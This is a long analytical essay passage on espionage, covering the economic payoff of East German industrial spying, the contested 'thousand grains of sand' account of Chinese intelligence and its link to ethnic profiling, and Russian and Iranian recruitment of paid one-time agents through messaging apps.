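The spies may have concentrated on industries that were going to catch up anyway. To address this possibility, the economists made one estimate using only reports from informants who were already active at the start of the period, and another using the loss of information when informants stopped reporting. In the 2017 version, both gave somewhat larger effects. The second estimate is less convincing if informants stopped because the service had lost interest in their industry, and the records do not include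 the reasons they stopped. The economists also found no effect of the reports on the gap between West Germany and other developed economies, as expected if only East Germany benefited.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its total size. The 2017 version put average West German productivity 189 percent above the East German level in 1989 and estimated that the gap would have been 6.3 percentage points wider without espionage. That is roughly equivalent to a loss of about 2 percent on the measure used in the 2020 version, which estimated 13.3 percent. Most of the difference probably comes from how each version calculated the total, because the estimated effect of one standard deviation hardly changed, from 6.9 to 7.3 points.

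Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information, which is consistent with the Soviets considering only a small share of their requirements most significant. The benefit was also largest in industries that were already close to the West German level. But espionage tended to displace East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis, whose work the 2017 version discusses, considered the programme a failure because secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson call it a success, though even with the stolen material, West German productivity in electronics and computing was still more than five times East Germany's in 1989.

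The result may not apply to other countries. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary from the Barcelona School of Economics, points out that East Germany had a planned economy and faced a trade embargo, and that spying technology has since changed. It suggests that the findings may still apply to strongly centralised states such as China, which also has a technology-gathering bureaucracy. The embargo matters most for that comparison, because stolen technology is worth more to a country that cannot buy it.

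## China and the "thousand grains of sand" claim

Since the 1980s, American counterintelligence officials have described China as the leading practitioner of distributed espionage. They say China relies less on trained spies than on students, scientists and business travellers, who each bring home a small piece of information for someone in China to combine with the rest. This is usually called the "thousand grains of sand" approach, and sometimes the mosaic, human wave or vacuum cleaner approach. The account is partly true, but the part that is wrong has led investigators to suspect people because of their ancestry.

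### The parable of the beach

The name comes from a parable about taking sand from a beach. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Acquiesced in China Spying, Record Shows* quotes an early version from a 1987 speech by James Geer, then the FBI's assistant director for intelligence. If each grain of sand were a piece of information, Geer said, the Soviets would land men from a submarine at night and carry off a bucketful, while the Chinese would send 100,000 bathers in broad daylight, each of whom would take home one grain.

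Later writers often credit other people. OODA Loop, a security website, attributes the parable to the journalist David Wise, whose book *Tiger Trap* (Wise, 2011) opens with a chapter called "A thousand grains of sand". But Wise based the book on interviews with FBI counterintelligence officers. A review in The Washington Times (2011) quotes one of them, Paul Moore, on Chinese methods. Moore, the FBI's leading China specialist from 1975 to 1998, told the parable himself. James Lilley, a former CIA officer and ambassador to China, told Frontline in the interview *China is different* that he thought the parable came from a book by Nicholas Eftimiades, a former CIA analyst, but that book appeared in 1994, seven years after Geer's speech.

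The parable therefore circulated in the FBI before any of these books appeared. Peter Mattis, a former government analyst and the best-known critic of the claim, also traces it to the FBI of the 1980s in *A Guide to Chinese Intelligence Operations* (Mattis, 2015). Moore was already working on China at the FBI when Geer spoke, so he may have invented it or picked it up from colleagues.

The details vary with the teller:

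| Teller | People on the beach | How they bring back the sand |
|---|---|---|
| Geer | 100,000 | Each picks up one grain |
| Moore | 10,000 | They go home and shake out their towels |
| Lilley | 500 | Each fills a small can during a picnic |
| Wise | 1,000 | Each has instructions to take one grain |

The difference in instructions matters much more than the difference in numbers. In Wise's version a coordinator divides the work before anyone leaves home, whereas in Moore's nobody is told to collect anything and the sand sticks to their towels. Moore meant this seriously. Hannas, Mulvenon and Puglisi (2013), in *Traditional Chinese Espionage*, a chapter of their book on Chinese industrial espionage, quote him as saying that the Chinese effort lacked central direction, duplicated its own work and was inefficient. He thought that with enough people involved, nobody had to supervise them.

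The two versions would look different to an investigator. Giving a thousand tourists assignments requires contacts that could leave shared traces. Moore's bathers would leave no such traces abroad, because any coordination would begin only after they returned. According to Mattis, the FBI noticed roughly this pattern in the 1980s, when many Chinese travellers seemed to collect information at random and their government approached them once they were home.

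### Espionage without evidence

Moore made the strongest case for the claim in an interview for Salon's *Espionage without evidence* (1999). He said Chinese scientists did most of the collecting, nearly always in China, by talking to American colleagues at conferences and in private. They hoped a visitor would tell them slightly more than he should after a full day and a few drinks. The information did not have to be classified, and they rarely asked for a document. Counterintelligence officers therefore had no secret meetings to photograph or stolen papers to find.

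At least one case fits this description closely. In January 1985 a Chinese scientist approached Peter Lee, an American nuclear scientist, in a Beijing hotel room, told him that China was a poor country and asked for help. According to court records cited by Hannas and colleagues, Lee described his research on simulating nuclear detonations. On a later trip he told another group about his work on tracking submarines. His hosts paid for his travel and accommodation, but the prosecutor conceded that money was not his main motive.

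The number of visitors made such contacts hard to monitor. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported 3,000 Chinese students in the Los Angeles area and only four Soviet ones. T. Van Magers, an FBI agent until 2002, told Frontline that the Chinese usually let their sources decide what would be useful. If a source had received no specific instructions, prosecutors would find it hard to prove espionage in court.

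If China can learn enough from such conversations, a detection threshold offers little protection, since no single conversation would reach it. But an investigator who accepts this argument cannot learn much from finding no evidence, because he would expect to find equally little on an innocent scientist and a successful collector. The mosaic theory has the same weakness when an agency uses it to withhold documents. Moore also seems to have overstated his point, since Lee admitted what he had done and a court convicted him.

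### Chin, Kuo and Shriver

Mattis (2012), in *Beyond Spy vs. Spy*, sums up the conventional view in four tenets: Chinese intelligence concentrates on ethnic Chinese sources, uses amateurs instead of professional officers, avoids the tradecraft (methods of secret meeting and communication) that Western services would recognise, and gathers large amounts of low-grade information, much of it unclassified. Mattis rejects all four, and three cases in his testimony to a congressional commission, *Chinese Human Intelligence Operations against the United States* (Mattis, 2016), show why.

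Chinese intelligence recruited Larry Wu-Tai Chin while he was working for the American mission in Nanjing, before the People's Republic existed. He spied for almost forty years, first as an army interpreter and later as a translator at the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, the part of the CIA that translated foreign news. When he had documents to deliver, he mailed a letter to an address in Hong Kong to signal for a meeting in Canada at a prearranged time, where he handed them to a courier. A Chinese defector exposed him in 1985.

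Chin's pay is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times puts it at about $10,000 a year, while Mattis says he may have received more than $1 million in all. Hannas and colleagues report that he deposited over $192,000 in Hong Kong between December 1978 and June 1983. That is more than $40,000 a year, so $10,000 is probably too low for his last years of spying.

A journalist who covered Chin's trial recalls in ProPublica that intelligence officials presented Chin as typical of Chinese espionage and liked to use the sand analogy. But Chin was a single agent who took secret documents for decades, which is almost the opposite of many people each collecting a little information.

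Kuo Tai-Shen was a furniture salesman in Louisiana and a naturalised American citizen. China's military intelligence department (2PLA) recruited him during a business trip to China in the 1990s. He had no access to American secrets, so his handlers encouraged him to find people who did. He recruited James Fondren, a retired officer who later worked for the U.S. Pacific Command and sold him "opinion papers" for $350 to $800 each. He also recruited Gregg Bergersen, a Defense Department official who let him take notes from a classified list of possible arms sales to Taiwan. As an intermediary, Kuo hid China's role from Bergersen, who thought Kuo worked for Taiwan.

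Glenn Duffie Shriver was a recent American graduate living in China. Chinese intelligence, probably the civilian Ministry of State Security (MSS), found him through an essay contest on US-China relations that it ran to identify promising recruits. It paid him $70,000 to seek a US government job. He failed the State Department's entrance exam twice and then applied to the CIA. The FBI arrested him in 2010.

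### How well the four tenets hold up

These cases only partly contradict the belief that China relies on amateurs. Kuo was an amateur, but professional officers directed him. Mattis explains that Chinese officers tend to stay in China and send their agents abroad, so foreign investigators often see only the agents. He concedes that their work can look amateurish "because it is".

A crowd of amateurs would also be a security risk. Matthew Brazil (2020) writes in *A Better Debate is Needed about Beijing's Espionage* that the MSS involves as few people as possible in each operation to keep it secret.

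Mattis knows of no recorded case in which Chinese intelligence used a dead drop, a hiding place where one person leaves something for another to collect, so the conventional view of its tradecraft is right on that point. But it did use other familiar methods. Chin used letters and couriers, and Kuo encrypted his emails to a Chinese official who used accounts under false names and five telephone numbers. As a precaution, Chinese intelligence usually met agents in China or a third country, where the FBI could not easily follow them.

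The belief in low-grade collection is less well supported. Investigators searching the rubbish of Chi Mak, an engineer who passed submarine technology to China, found a shredded list of technologies that included torpedoes, submarine propulsion and electronics for aircraft carriers. Dongfan Chung, an engineer at Rockwell and Boeing, took documents that matched lists he had received from Chinese officials. As in the Soviet programme, someone had worked out which technologies were missing and requested them.

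Hannas and colleagues also object that collecting many small pieces of information works only if someone combines them. They think it likely that China gathers such pieces, but that different offices hold them and nobody puts them together. Chinese government bodies of equal rank cannot give one another orders, and the MSS has little reason to share what it finds with the military.

The evidence that Chinese analysis is weak is the least secure part of the case against the claim. Mattis himself, quoted in their chapter, called it "impressionistic", and it dates from before 2013. In 2012 he wrote that nobody outside China knew what happened to the data its hackers were taking. In 2016 he suggested a plausible use for such data. Chinese intelligence could use personnel files stolen from the U.S. Office of Personnel Management, which covered millions of Americans with security clearances, to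 recognise a person of interest as soon as he applied for a visa. If it does, it is already combining information from different sources.

The tenet about ethnic Chinese sources has the most evidence. A 2004 US government handbook, cited by Hannas and colleagues, estimated that 98 percent of the MSS's recruitment efforts in the United States targeted Chinese Americans. That figure may be too high, because American officers who mainly watch and interview Chinese Americans will mainly hear about approaches to them. Still, the known cases show a strong pattern of recruiting ethnic Chinese sources.

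Moore argued that Chinese officials focused on Chinese Americans because they found it easier to meet them and win their trust. Mattis gives a similar reason. He argues that officers who grew up with little contact with foreigners, and who work from inside China, will recruit the people they know how to talk to. They also spend much of their effort on Taiwan and on dissidents abroad, where most of the useful sources are Chinese. But in his view the pattern reflects what the officers are able to do, so it should weaken as they gain experience. The cases of Bergersen, Fondren and Shriver, none of whom was ethnically Chinese, fit that expectation. Even Notra Trulock, a former Energy Department intelligence chief who took the threat from China very seriously, told Frontline that Moore's focus on ethnicity was far too narrow.

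These cases refute the idea that China does without professional spies, but they cannot show how much it learns from casual conversations, because these rarely lead to arrests.

### The separate bureaucracy for foreign technology

Mattis thinks the confusion arose because observers treated two systems as one. The MSS and military intelligence recruit and run agents. A different bureaucracy, centred on the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC), collects and catalogues foreign scientific publications. Chinese researchers can ask it for particular material or for a briefing on the state of a field. This work is legal, and according to Mattis, this bureaucracy rather than the intelligence services runs most of China's effort to acquire foreign science and technology. Some people within the system credit it with cutting research costs by 40 to 50 percent, though this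 figure, like the Soviet savings, is the collectors' own estimate.

Outside both systems, companies, research institutes and individuals steal technology for their own benefit. Mattis argues that Beijing has in effect created a market for this by rewarding those who bring useful technology home. These thieves are amateurs at espionage but experts in their subjects. Unlike a KGB officer working from the Soviet list, an engineer stuck on a design already knows which part he needs.

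In The Diplomat's *China's Misunderstood Spies*, Mattis describes a review of roughly 30 confirmed technology cases by Amy Brown, then a graduate student at Georgetown University. She found that the intelligence services used traditional, targeted methods to obtain important defence systems, while the scattered collection of minor parts usually involved companies, research institutes and other organisations outside the services. The sample is small, but this difference explains how both sides could find examples to support their views.

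It also suggests that much of what officials called grains of sand was not one distributed operation. Many separate buyers, each with a single collector, may look from outside like one coordinator with a thousand collectors. Investigators who look for common traces among them will find few, because nobody has coordinated them. (The same question of who directs whom arises with the Chinese companies accused of copying American AI models.)

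Hannas and colleagues share most of Mattis's objections to the parable, but they do not think the threat is small. Most of their book concerns what they call non-traditional collection, and they find that Chinese scientific organisations, as well as the intelligence services, use many kinds of collectors. In 2018 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, similarly called Chinese espionage a "whole state effort" that used "nontraditional collectors" alongside professional officers. As a university example, Van Magers described how an institute in Shenyang that builds cruise missiles might sponsor a student to go to the United States and bring back what it needs.

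That is a reasonable concern about a particular student with a particular sponsor, but some American politicians have gone much further. Brazil cites a report that President Trump told a group of business leaders in August 2018 that almost every Chinese student in the country was a spy. There have been real cases. *A look at China from inside the FBI, with Mike Feinberg* mentions Fengyun Shi, who was convicted of photographing a military installation from the air. But such cases are very little evidence about other Chinese students.

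Investigators should care whether a ministry or a competitor stole a company's designs, because the two leave different evidence. The MSS has officers and agents whom counterintelligence can identify and follow. But in one case that Brazil cites, an agricultural company carefully chose its own collector, Robert Mo, who hid his work even from his family. Watching Chinese intelligence officers would not have exposed him.

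### What the case counts can show

Several people have tried to measure Chinese espionage by counting cases. *Inside The Massive PRC Intelligence Machine Working On US Soil* (Cooper, 2025) reports that Eftimiades based a new book on nearly 900 cases. The FBI said it opened a China-related investigation every 10 hours in 2020 and every 12 hours in 2021. *Taiwan is Losing its Spy Wars with China* converts these rates to about 876 and 730 new cases a year.

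These totals are evidence of a large problem, but they measure different things. An investigation begins with a suspicion, which may be wrong. The Justice Department brings few cases to trial each year and does not publish how many investigations it has closed, so nobody outside the government can tell how often the suspicions were justified.

The totals also depend on how hard officials look. Bruce Carlson, who ran the FBI's counterintelligence division, said economic espionage charges against Chinese defendants grew by about 15 percent a year from 2000 to 2005. The number of FBI agents working on Chinese counterintelligence rose from 150 in 2001 to 350 in 2007, which is also about 15 percent a year. Hannas and colleagues present the extra agents as a response to the threat, and they may be right, but more agents would also find more cases even if the amount of espionage stayed the same.

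A set of known cases is also biased because it leaves out everyone who escaped notice. It over-represents careless thieves and people the FBI already watches. It can show which methods some Chinese collectors have used, but its proportions may be far from those among all collectors.

### How ancestry became a reason for suspicion

An investigator who believes that ordinary people do most of China's spying, without payment, instructions or secret meetings, has almost no behaviour to look for. He can only consider who a person is, whether they have relatives in China and whether they travel there. Harry Brandon, a former head of FBI counterintelligence, openly defended this approach in Salon, saying that the FBI targeted Chinese Americans because Beijing did. Yet he also guessed that 99.99 percent of them would have nothing to do with overtures from Beijing. If that is even roughly right, ancestry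 is almost no evidence that a particular person is a spy.

Most known recruits can be Chinese American even though hardly any Chinese Americans are recruits. The American Conservative's *Playing the Race Card to Protect Chinese Spies* (2023) overlooks this when it argues that considering a suspect's country of birth is common sense. Edward Appel, a former FBI agent, made a better argument to Frontline, that close relatives in China are worth looking at because the government there could threaten them. But that argument concerns one person's family, and it applies equally to someone with no Chinese ancestry whose wife's parents live in Shanghai.

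The parable gave officials a theory that made secret surveillance of Chinese American scientists seem reasonable, but it did not create the suspicion behind that surveillance. The Intercept's *The FBI's China Obsession* (2020) describes such surveillance long before the recent cases, and opens with Harry Sheng, an engineer at a Michigan defence contractor in 1973.

The best-known case is that of Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Robert Vrooman, the laboratory's former counterintelligence chief, swore that investigators had singled Lee out because of his ethnicity. An official review found that they had not exclusively targeted Chinese Americans, and Attorney General Janet Reno testified that only half of the 12 suspects had Asian American surnames, though half is still a large share. Investigators also had other reasons to look at Lee, including his unreported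 contacts with Chinese weapons scientists. The government accused him of copying nuclear secrets onto portable tapes and brought 59 charges, but the case ended with Lee pleading guilty to a single felony.

Moore told Loeb (2000) that Lee could hardly have done more to attract suspicion. But he had also told Salon that Chinese intelligence would never ask a scientist to copy classified files, because the risk was too great. By Moore's own theory, the copying for which Lee was charged was poor evidence that he was working for China.

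The prosecutions of Sherry Chen and of Xi Xiaoxing, a professor at Temple University, both collapsed in 2015, and Mattis blames sloppy investigative work. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese technology theft. The Biden administration ended it in 2022 after complaints of ethnic profiling, part of a dispute that was already decades old.

A policy that treats possible informants as suspects harms counterintelligence most directly by discouraging them from helping. An FBI official named Godfrey told the Los Angeles Times in 1988 that most American successes against Chinese spying had come with help from Chinese Americans. By 2011, Mattis was warning in The Diplomat that Chinese communities in the United States had become suspicious of the FBI. Their help is one of the few ways to learn about an approach that leaves no documents.

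The United States has also lost scientists. In the 1950s it drove out Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist, in what Hannas and colleagues call a genuine injustice. He went on to found China's missile programme. According to Mattis, he also helped organise the country's collection of foreign scientific knowledge, a system that American officials later found hard to understand.

Officials who look for amateurs may also miss professionals. Hannas and colleagues suggest that Chinese intelligence may have chosen Shriver partly because it expected a white applicant to attract less scrutiny. This is speculation, but Shriver was already applying to the CIA when the FBI arrested him. Too much caution also has drawbacks. Mattis criticises the Justice Department for declining to prosecute a translator who admitted taking money from people she believed to be Chinese intelligence officers.

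### The position in 2026

Official warnings now focus more on people's access. In June 2026, *A Strange Email, a Five Eyes Warning, and the New Front Line of Chinese Espionage* (Wu, 2026) discussed a bulletin in which the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that foreign services were approaching journalists, academics, military personnel and people with security clearances. Such a warning applies to people like Bergersen as much as to people like Chin, and it relies on people to report approaches rather than on investigators to guess who might receive one.

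StrategyPage's *Chinese Overseas Subversion Operations* still presents the thousand grains of sand as Chinese practice and extends it to people of Chinese ancestry living abroad. The White House has proposed deep cuts at the FBI, according to The Bulwark. With fewer agents, the bureau would have even less time to investigate people whose only connection to a case is their ancestry.

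## One-time agents hired through messaging apps

Critics of the "grains of sand" claim doubted that anyone coordinated most of China's supposed collectors. There is less doubt about the people Russia now hires through messaging apps, because somebody sends them instructions and pays them. A stranger on Telegram, a messaging app popular with Russian speakers, offers a little money for a photograph of a railway line or an airbase, and whoever takes the job may never learn who wanted it. Polish intelligence officers call such people "single-use agents", according to Yaffa's February 2026 New Yorker article, *Inside Russia's Secret Campaign of Sabotage in Europe*.

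Most published research on these recruits concerns arson and other sabotage, but some recruits gather information before an attack, and others only gather information.

### Why Russia began hiring strangers

Russian intelligence officers in Europe had long posed as diplomats. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled about 600 more Russian diplomats, most of whom Yaffa describes as intelligence officers. Ukrinform's *Russia expands network of “single-use” agents across Europe* reports 82 expulsions from Bulgaria, 65 from Germany and 58 from Poland, citing Ukraine's foreign intelligence service. The European Union also ended a rule that had let Russians with diplomatic passports visit most European countries for 90 days without a visa, so officers could no longer easily fly in for a short job.

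The services also had more to do, because Russia now regarded Europe as the rear area of the war, where factories made weapons and trains carried them towards Ukraine. In late 2022 European officials began to notice vague offers of odd jobs in Russian-language chat groups. The timing fits the officials' explanation that recruits replaced expelled officers, but the war might have led to the same offers without any expulsions.

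Mass expulsions also removed many Soviet officers in the 1980s, but Moscow then had no way to offer work to thousands of strangers abroad. By 2022 it had the technology, and it soon had experienced recruiters. The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* (2026) relays a Financial Times report about former members of Wagner, the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenary group. They had signed up fighters in poor Russian regions, and Western officials say they now look for Europeans who need money. European Pravda's *Media* (2026) covers the same report and states that the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, relies more on criminals and diaspora communities, which are less effective for mass recruitment.

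Others besides Russia have used similar methods. A European official compared Russia's approach to the way Islamic State leaders in Syria and Iraq recruited followers in the West online and sent them basic instructions. Yaffa notes that Ukrainian services have also used unsuspecting locals inside Russia.

### The people between officer and recruit

Unnamed officials give slightly different estimates of how many people separate a Russian officer from a recruit. One told the Financial Times that the GRU, Russian military intelligence, typically has at least two layers of intermediaries. Another told Yaffa that there are on average at least three levels of separation. They may just be counting differently. If an officer hires a recruiter, who hires a second recruiter, who hires the recruit, there are two intermediaries but three steps. Both estimates can only be based on chains that someone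 managed to trace.

Yaffa describes one such chain. In spring 2024 a user called Q told Daniil Bardadim, a 17-year-old Ukrainian, to photograph the car park of an IKEA in Vilnius and film its mattress department. Some weeks later Q sent him back to plant an incendiary device. Bardadim got the work through Serhiy Chaliy, who had once employed him at a petrol station in Kherson. Polish investigators believe that Q was Oleksandr Varivoda, a Ukrainian living in southern Russia whom a Ukrainian court had convicted of large-scale theft. By their account, at least two intermediaries stood between the teenager and any Russian officer.

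A Polish security officer said different people handled recruitment, payment, cars and explosives, and none of them knew what the others were doing. In practice the separation was incomplete. Bardadim and Chaliy came from the same neighbourhood. Bardadim was supposed to tell nobody about one trip to Vilnius but took a friend along. When Chaliy fled after Bardadim's arrest, he talked about the operation in front of the man driving him, who later told the police.

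In *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (2026), Bart Schuurman, who studies political violence at Leiden University, found a similar mixture of planning and carelessness in the networks of 145 low-level agents. The networks look hierarchical and compartmentalised, but lapses by Russian officers sometimes exposed a direct link to their service.

An intermediary may also have little training. The American Foreign Policy Council summarises a New York Times report about Aleksei Kolosovsky, a retired taxi driver in a Russian village who appears to recruit people for sabotage schemes led by Russian intelligence officers.

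### The photographers at Ukrainian airfields

In August 2026 the SBU, Ukraine's security service, said it had broken up a network of 14 people who were photographing military airfields. According to the SBU's account, reported in Censor.NET's *"Hunting" for F-16s and Mirage 2000s*, the GRU first recruited a man from Lviv who ran a Telegram channel about aviation and had posted pictures of Ukrainian fighter jets in pro-Kremlin chat groups. He then enlisted 13 of his subscribers who owned good cameras and lived near airfields or other aviation sites.

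The subscribers photographed airfields, aircraft, crews and technicians, and wrote down when planes took off and landed. They stored the pictures in an online repository the blogger had given them access to, and he passed the pictures to a handler in Russia. The GRU had to recruit only the blogger. He asked his subscribers for the material and said it was for his channel.

The 14 were probably not all Russian agents in the ordinary sense. The SBU's statement, quoted in UNN's *В Украине разоблачили агентурную сеть гру рф*, describes the whole group as recruited by the enemy, but also says that the blogger used his 13 subscribers without their knowledge. The photographers hid in abandoned buildings near the bases, which suggests they knew the work was forbidden, but not that they knew whom it was for. When the SBU made its announcement, only the blogger, an accomplice and a military officer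 had received formal notices of suspicion.

The officer commanded an aviation squadron and, according to the SBU, volunteered the flight times of combat helicopters. He was a conventional source, because one man in his position could supply a timetable that outsiders would have to watch for many days to reconstruct.

The network had to observe the fighter jets from outside the fence. A photograph of one F-16 on a runway soon goes out of date. Flight times from several bases over several weeks are more useful because they could show where the aircraft usually stay overnight and how long they remain on the ground. A report that nothing flew would also be useful, as with the Belgian train counts, because it might mean the jets had moved.

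The SBU says the network enabled Russia to plan and carry out attacks on airfields, but the published accounts do not connect it to any particular strike or explain how the SBU found the group. The SBU may have seen the blogger's posts in pro-Kremlin chats, which Ukrainian counterintelligence could read as easily as the GRU could. The shared repository was another weak point because it held the work of people who might otherwise have had no visible connection. The SBU also blocked four Telegram channels and ten groups where people shared such material. The investigation was still open at the time, so no court had tested the SBU's claims.

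### The cameras beside Polish railways

Yaffa describes a group of more than a dozen recruits whom police uncovered in Lublin, in eastern Poland, in the spring of 2023. Most were Ukrainians and Belarusians, and one was a Russian professional hockey player. Their handler, a Telegram user called Andrei, had started some of them on leaflets and stickers against NATO and Polish support for Ukraine. Members later received money to place surveillance cameras along railway lines that carried military and humanitarian aid to Ukraine.

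A camera can do much of a Belgian train watcher's job around the clock and send its pictures without a courier. But someone has to buy and install it, and it then stays beside the track as physical evidence.

The sticker jobs were probably a cheap way for handlers to test whether recruits they had never met would follow instructions and send proof. The jobs also gave police an early chance to notice the network, although they would have had to connect a minor case of political vandalism with something much more serious.

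Andrei also offered $10,000 to anyone who could derail a train bound for Ukraine, but the police arrested the group before anyone did. In December 2023 a court in Lublin convicted 14 members and sentenced them to between 13 months and six years. The convictions covered preparations for sabotage as well as spying, so the sentences do not show how severely the court would have punished the camera work alone.

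### Iran's recruits in Israel

Iran has hired Israelis in a similar way. In October 2024 Israeli police and the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, announced the arrest of seven Israelis from Haifa and northern Israel. They said the group had carried out about 600 tasks for Iranian handlers over two years, including photographing the defence headquarters in Tel Aviv, the Ramat David air base and the Nevatim air base, which Iran fired missiles at in 2024.

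If the investigators' allegations are right, the group averaged nearly six tasks a week, so its members were not one-time agents. The authorities put their total pay at hundreds of thousands of dollars, or at least a few hundred dollars per task. Repeated visits to bases let Iran see what had changed since the last photograph, but they also gave the Shin Bet many more chances to notice the same people.

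### Twenty million advertisements

Ukrainian military intelligence said that more than 20 million "job" advertisements had appeared since the beginning of 2026, according to UNN's *Russia recruits agents in the EU via Telegram, WhatsApp, and Discord*. The agency named all three services and then said the advertisements were "on the platform", which seems to mean Discord, a chat service that began among video game players. But Vot Tak, a Russian-language news outlet, gives the same figure for Telegram.

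The number would be hard to interpret even if the platform were certain. It works out at more than 70,000 posts a day, too many to write by hand. According to the statement, most came from one-time accounts registered with phone numbers from India, Iran and several Middle Eastern countries. Software probably posted the same few texts repeatedly. UNN does not explain how military intelligence counted the posts or how it separated Russian offers from ordinary fraud, which makes similar promises of easy money. The figure therefore counts posts and is little evidence of how many jobs there were or how many people accepted one.

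Counts of known cases are far smaller. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, as reported by Ukrinform, lists 47 cases of espionage for Russia in Poland, 20 in Estonia and 19 in Latvia, and says that 12 European countries have accused a total of 130 people. *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, counts 151 incidents involving 172 people between February 2022 and February 2026, but the ICCT mainly studies attacks and plots. All the available totals probably understate collection more than sabotage, because newspapers report a fire even if nobody knows who started it, while a stranger photographing a railway junction leaves nothing for researchers to count.

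### What a task costs

Pay varies with the country and the risk. Kyrylo Budanov, who heads Ukraine's presidential office, said that officials there called recruits the "$300 people" after the standard price, according to LBC's *Inside Russia’s growing army of ‘disposable’ civilian agents recruited on Telegram*. Ukrainian military intelligence puts the range in the European Union at about $1,500 to $3,000, paid in cryptocurrency or through an intermediary's bank account once the handler has confirmed the result. The ICCT found that people who travelled to another country for a job mostly received only a few hundred euros.

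These figures include payments for both photography and arson. Jobs that only involve gathering information seem to pay near the low end. In autumn 2025, Dutch police arrested two teenagers who had allegedly walked around a government district in The Hague with an app that intercepts data from nearby networks. A Dutch security source told Yaffa that they collected data from about a thousand networks and that a handler in a Telegram group linked to Russian hackers had offered them several hundred dollars, which would be less than a dollar per network.

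The ICCT also found that handlers often began with very small payments for simple tasks and then raised both the pay and the difficulty. The first payment may therefore be low more because the handler is testing the recruit than because the information is worth little to him.

### Who takes the work

The typical recruit appears to be older than the teenage refugee often portrayed in news reports. The 145 agents in Schuurman's set were mostly men, typically in their mid-thirties, with Ukrainians, Russians, Moldovans and Bulgarians heavily over-represented. The ICCT's 172 people included 11 under 18 and another 14 aged 18 to 21, so about 85 percent were over 21. About a quarter had a criminal record.

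The ICCT and the police both found that money was the main motive. A Polish security officer told Yaffa that only two of 62 suspects arrested in sabotage investigations seemed to have acted mainly out of sympathy for Russia. The ICCT found clear pro-Kremlin views in 15 percent of its cases, but most of those people were also willing to take payment.

The nationalities in these lists are of very little use in judging any one person. About seven million people have fled Ukraine since 2022, so even if all 172 people in the ICCT's data were Ukrainian refugees, which they were not, they would make up fewer than one refugee in 40,000. The ICCT describes a more useful warning sign, a message to a refugee from an old acquaintance who stayed in occupied territory and works for the GRU. That is a reason to ask refugees to report such messages.

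The term "one-time agent" is disputed. More than a third of the agents Schuurman studied took part in several operations, and over a quarter worked in more than one country. Kevin Riehle, a scholar of Russian intelligence, argues in The Moscow Times' *Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works* (2026) that the phrase draws attention away from uncaught recruits who are moving on to more complex work. The progression from stickers to cameras in Lublin supports his argument.

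Schuurman's figures may nevertheless overstate how often Russia reuses people because, like the counts of Chinese cases, they include only known agents. Someone who takes one photograph and deletes the app may never be noticed, but each additional job is another chance of getting caught.

### How cases came to light

Strangers hired by handlers sometimes go to the police. In April 2024 an acquaintance asked a Ukrainian woman in Vilnius to pick up a package from a luggage locker. She became uneasy when she saw a pistol and a Russian flag on the handler's profile, and the Lithuanian police heard about it through her sister. They replaced the detonators in the package with harmless copies, added a tracker and had her carry on as if nothing had happened. When Bardadim collected the package, they followed his bus and arrested him. According to a Polish minister, his arrest started the investigation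 that connected a huge fire at a Warsaw shopping centre to Russia.

Amateurs also make mistakes that a professional probably would not. A man in Latvia who had gone on Telegram to buy marijuana ended up photographing a military airbase for a handler on the app. He wrote the instructions on a sheet of paper, doodled an aeroplane on it, and then dropped the sheet, which a local woman found.

Phone and payment records are most useful once the police have a suspect. The best public example is the London prosecution of six Bulgarians, who were a long-running group rather than one-time recruits. They planned to drive around an American base near Stuttgart with equipment that imitates a mobile phone mast, to record the identities of phones belonging to Ukrainian soldiers they believed were training there on Patriot air defence systems. Russia could have used those identities to find and kill the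 soldiers. British police arrested most of the group on 8 February 2023, as it was preparing to leave. Three members pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted the others in March 2025. *Putin's Spies for Hire* (Richterova, 2025) reports that the evidence included 80,000 Telegram messages and financial and travel records.

Remote tasking means the handler doesn't have to meet the agent in person, but it also puts nearly everything in writing. An agent's phone may hold every instruction he received, along with the photographs he sent back, whereas the Germans who intercepted Frankignoul's tram in 1916 got one batch of reports. Ed Bogan, a former CIA officer quoted by LBC, thinks that cheap recruits are harder to stop in advance but often easier to identify afterwards.

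The recruits also tend to know one another. About 90 percent of the people in the ICCT's data acted with at least one other person, often in larger groups. One arrest can therefore lead to the arrest of other recruits, even when none of them can identify the officer in charge.

### Whether "trash fishing" works

Indrek Kannik, who directs a security research centre in Estonia, calls mass recruitment on social media "trash fishing" because so few attempts succeed. The Week's *The secret lives of Russian saboteurs* quotes him and Richard Moore, then the head of MI6, who said that criminals working for Russia were unreliable and that the authorities usually caught them. But the Dutch security source thought that the chance of catching anyone was small and that many cases went unnoticed. They may both be right, because Moore was talking about criminals hired for a campaign that includes arson,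 while the Dutch source was talking about people who quietly collect data.

A low success rate matters less because failures cost the handler little. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an advertisement attracts 200 replies, ten people send a photograph, and five of the photographs are useful, or one for every forty replies. If the handler pays €300 for each photograph and nothing to the other 190 people, he spends €3,000, or €600 per useful photograph. That is very little compared with the cost of keeping an officer abroad. A German security source told reporters for OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* that such agents are "cheap, fast and safe", and that long chains of middlemen make it hard to establish who recruited them.

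The stronger objection is that recruits' reports may be unreliable. Q ordered Bardadim to buy a motorcycle helmet and wear it in the shop. Bardadim sent him a picture of a helmet he had found on the internet and went without one. He also bought only half the fuel that Q had ordered. A recruit sent to gather intelligence could deceive a handler in the same way, for example by sending an old photograph of an airfield. The handler can send a second person to check, and in one Lithuanian case the GRU's network used a Cuban to inspect the damage after an attempted arson. But each check costs money and adds another person who might talk.

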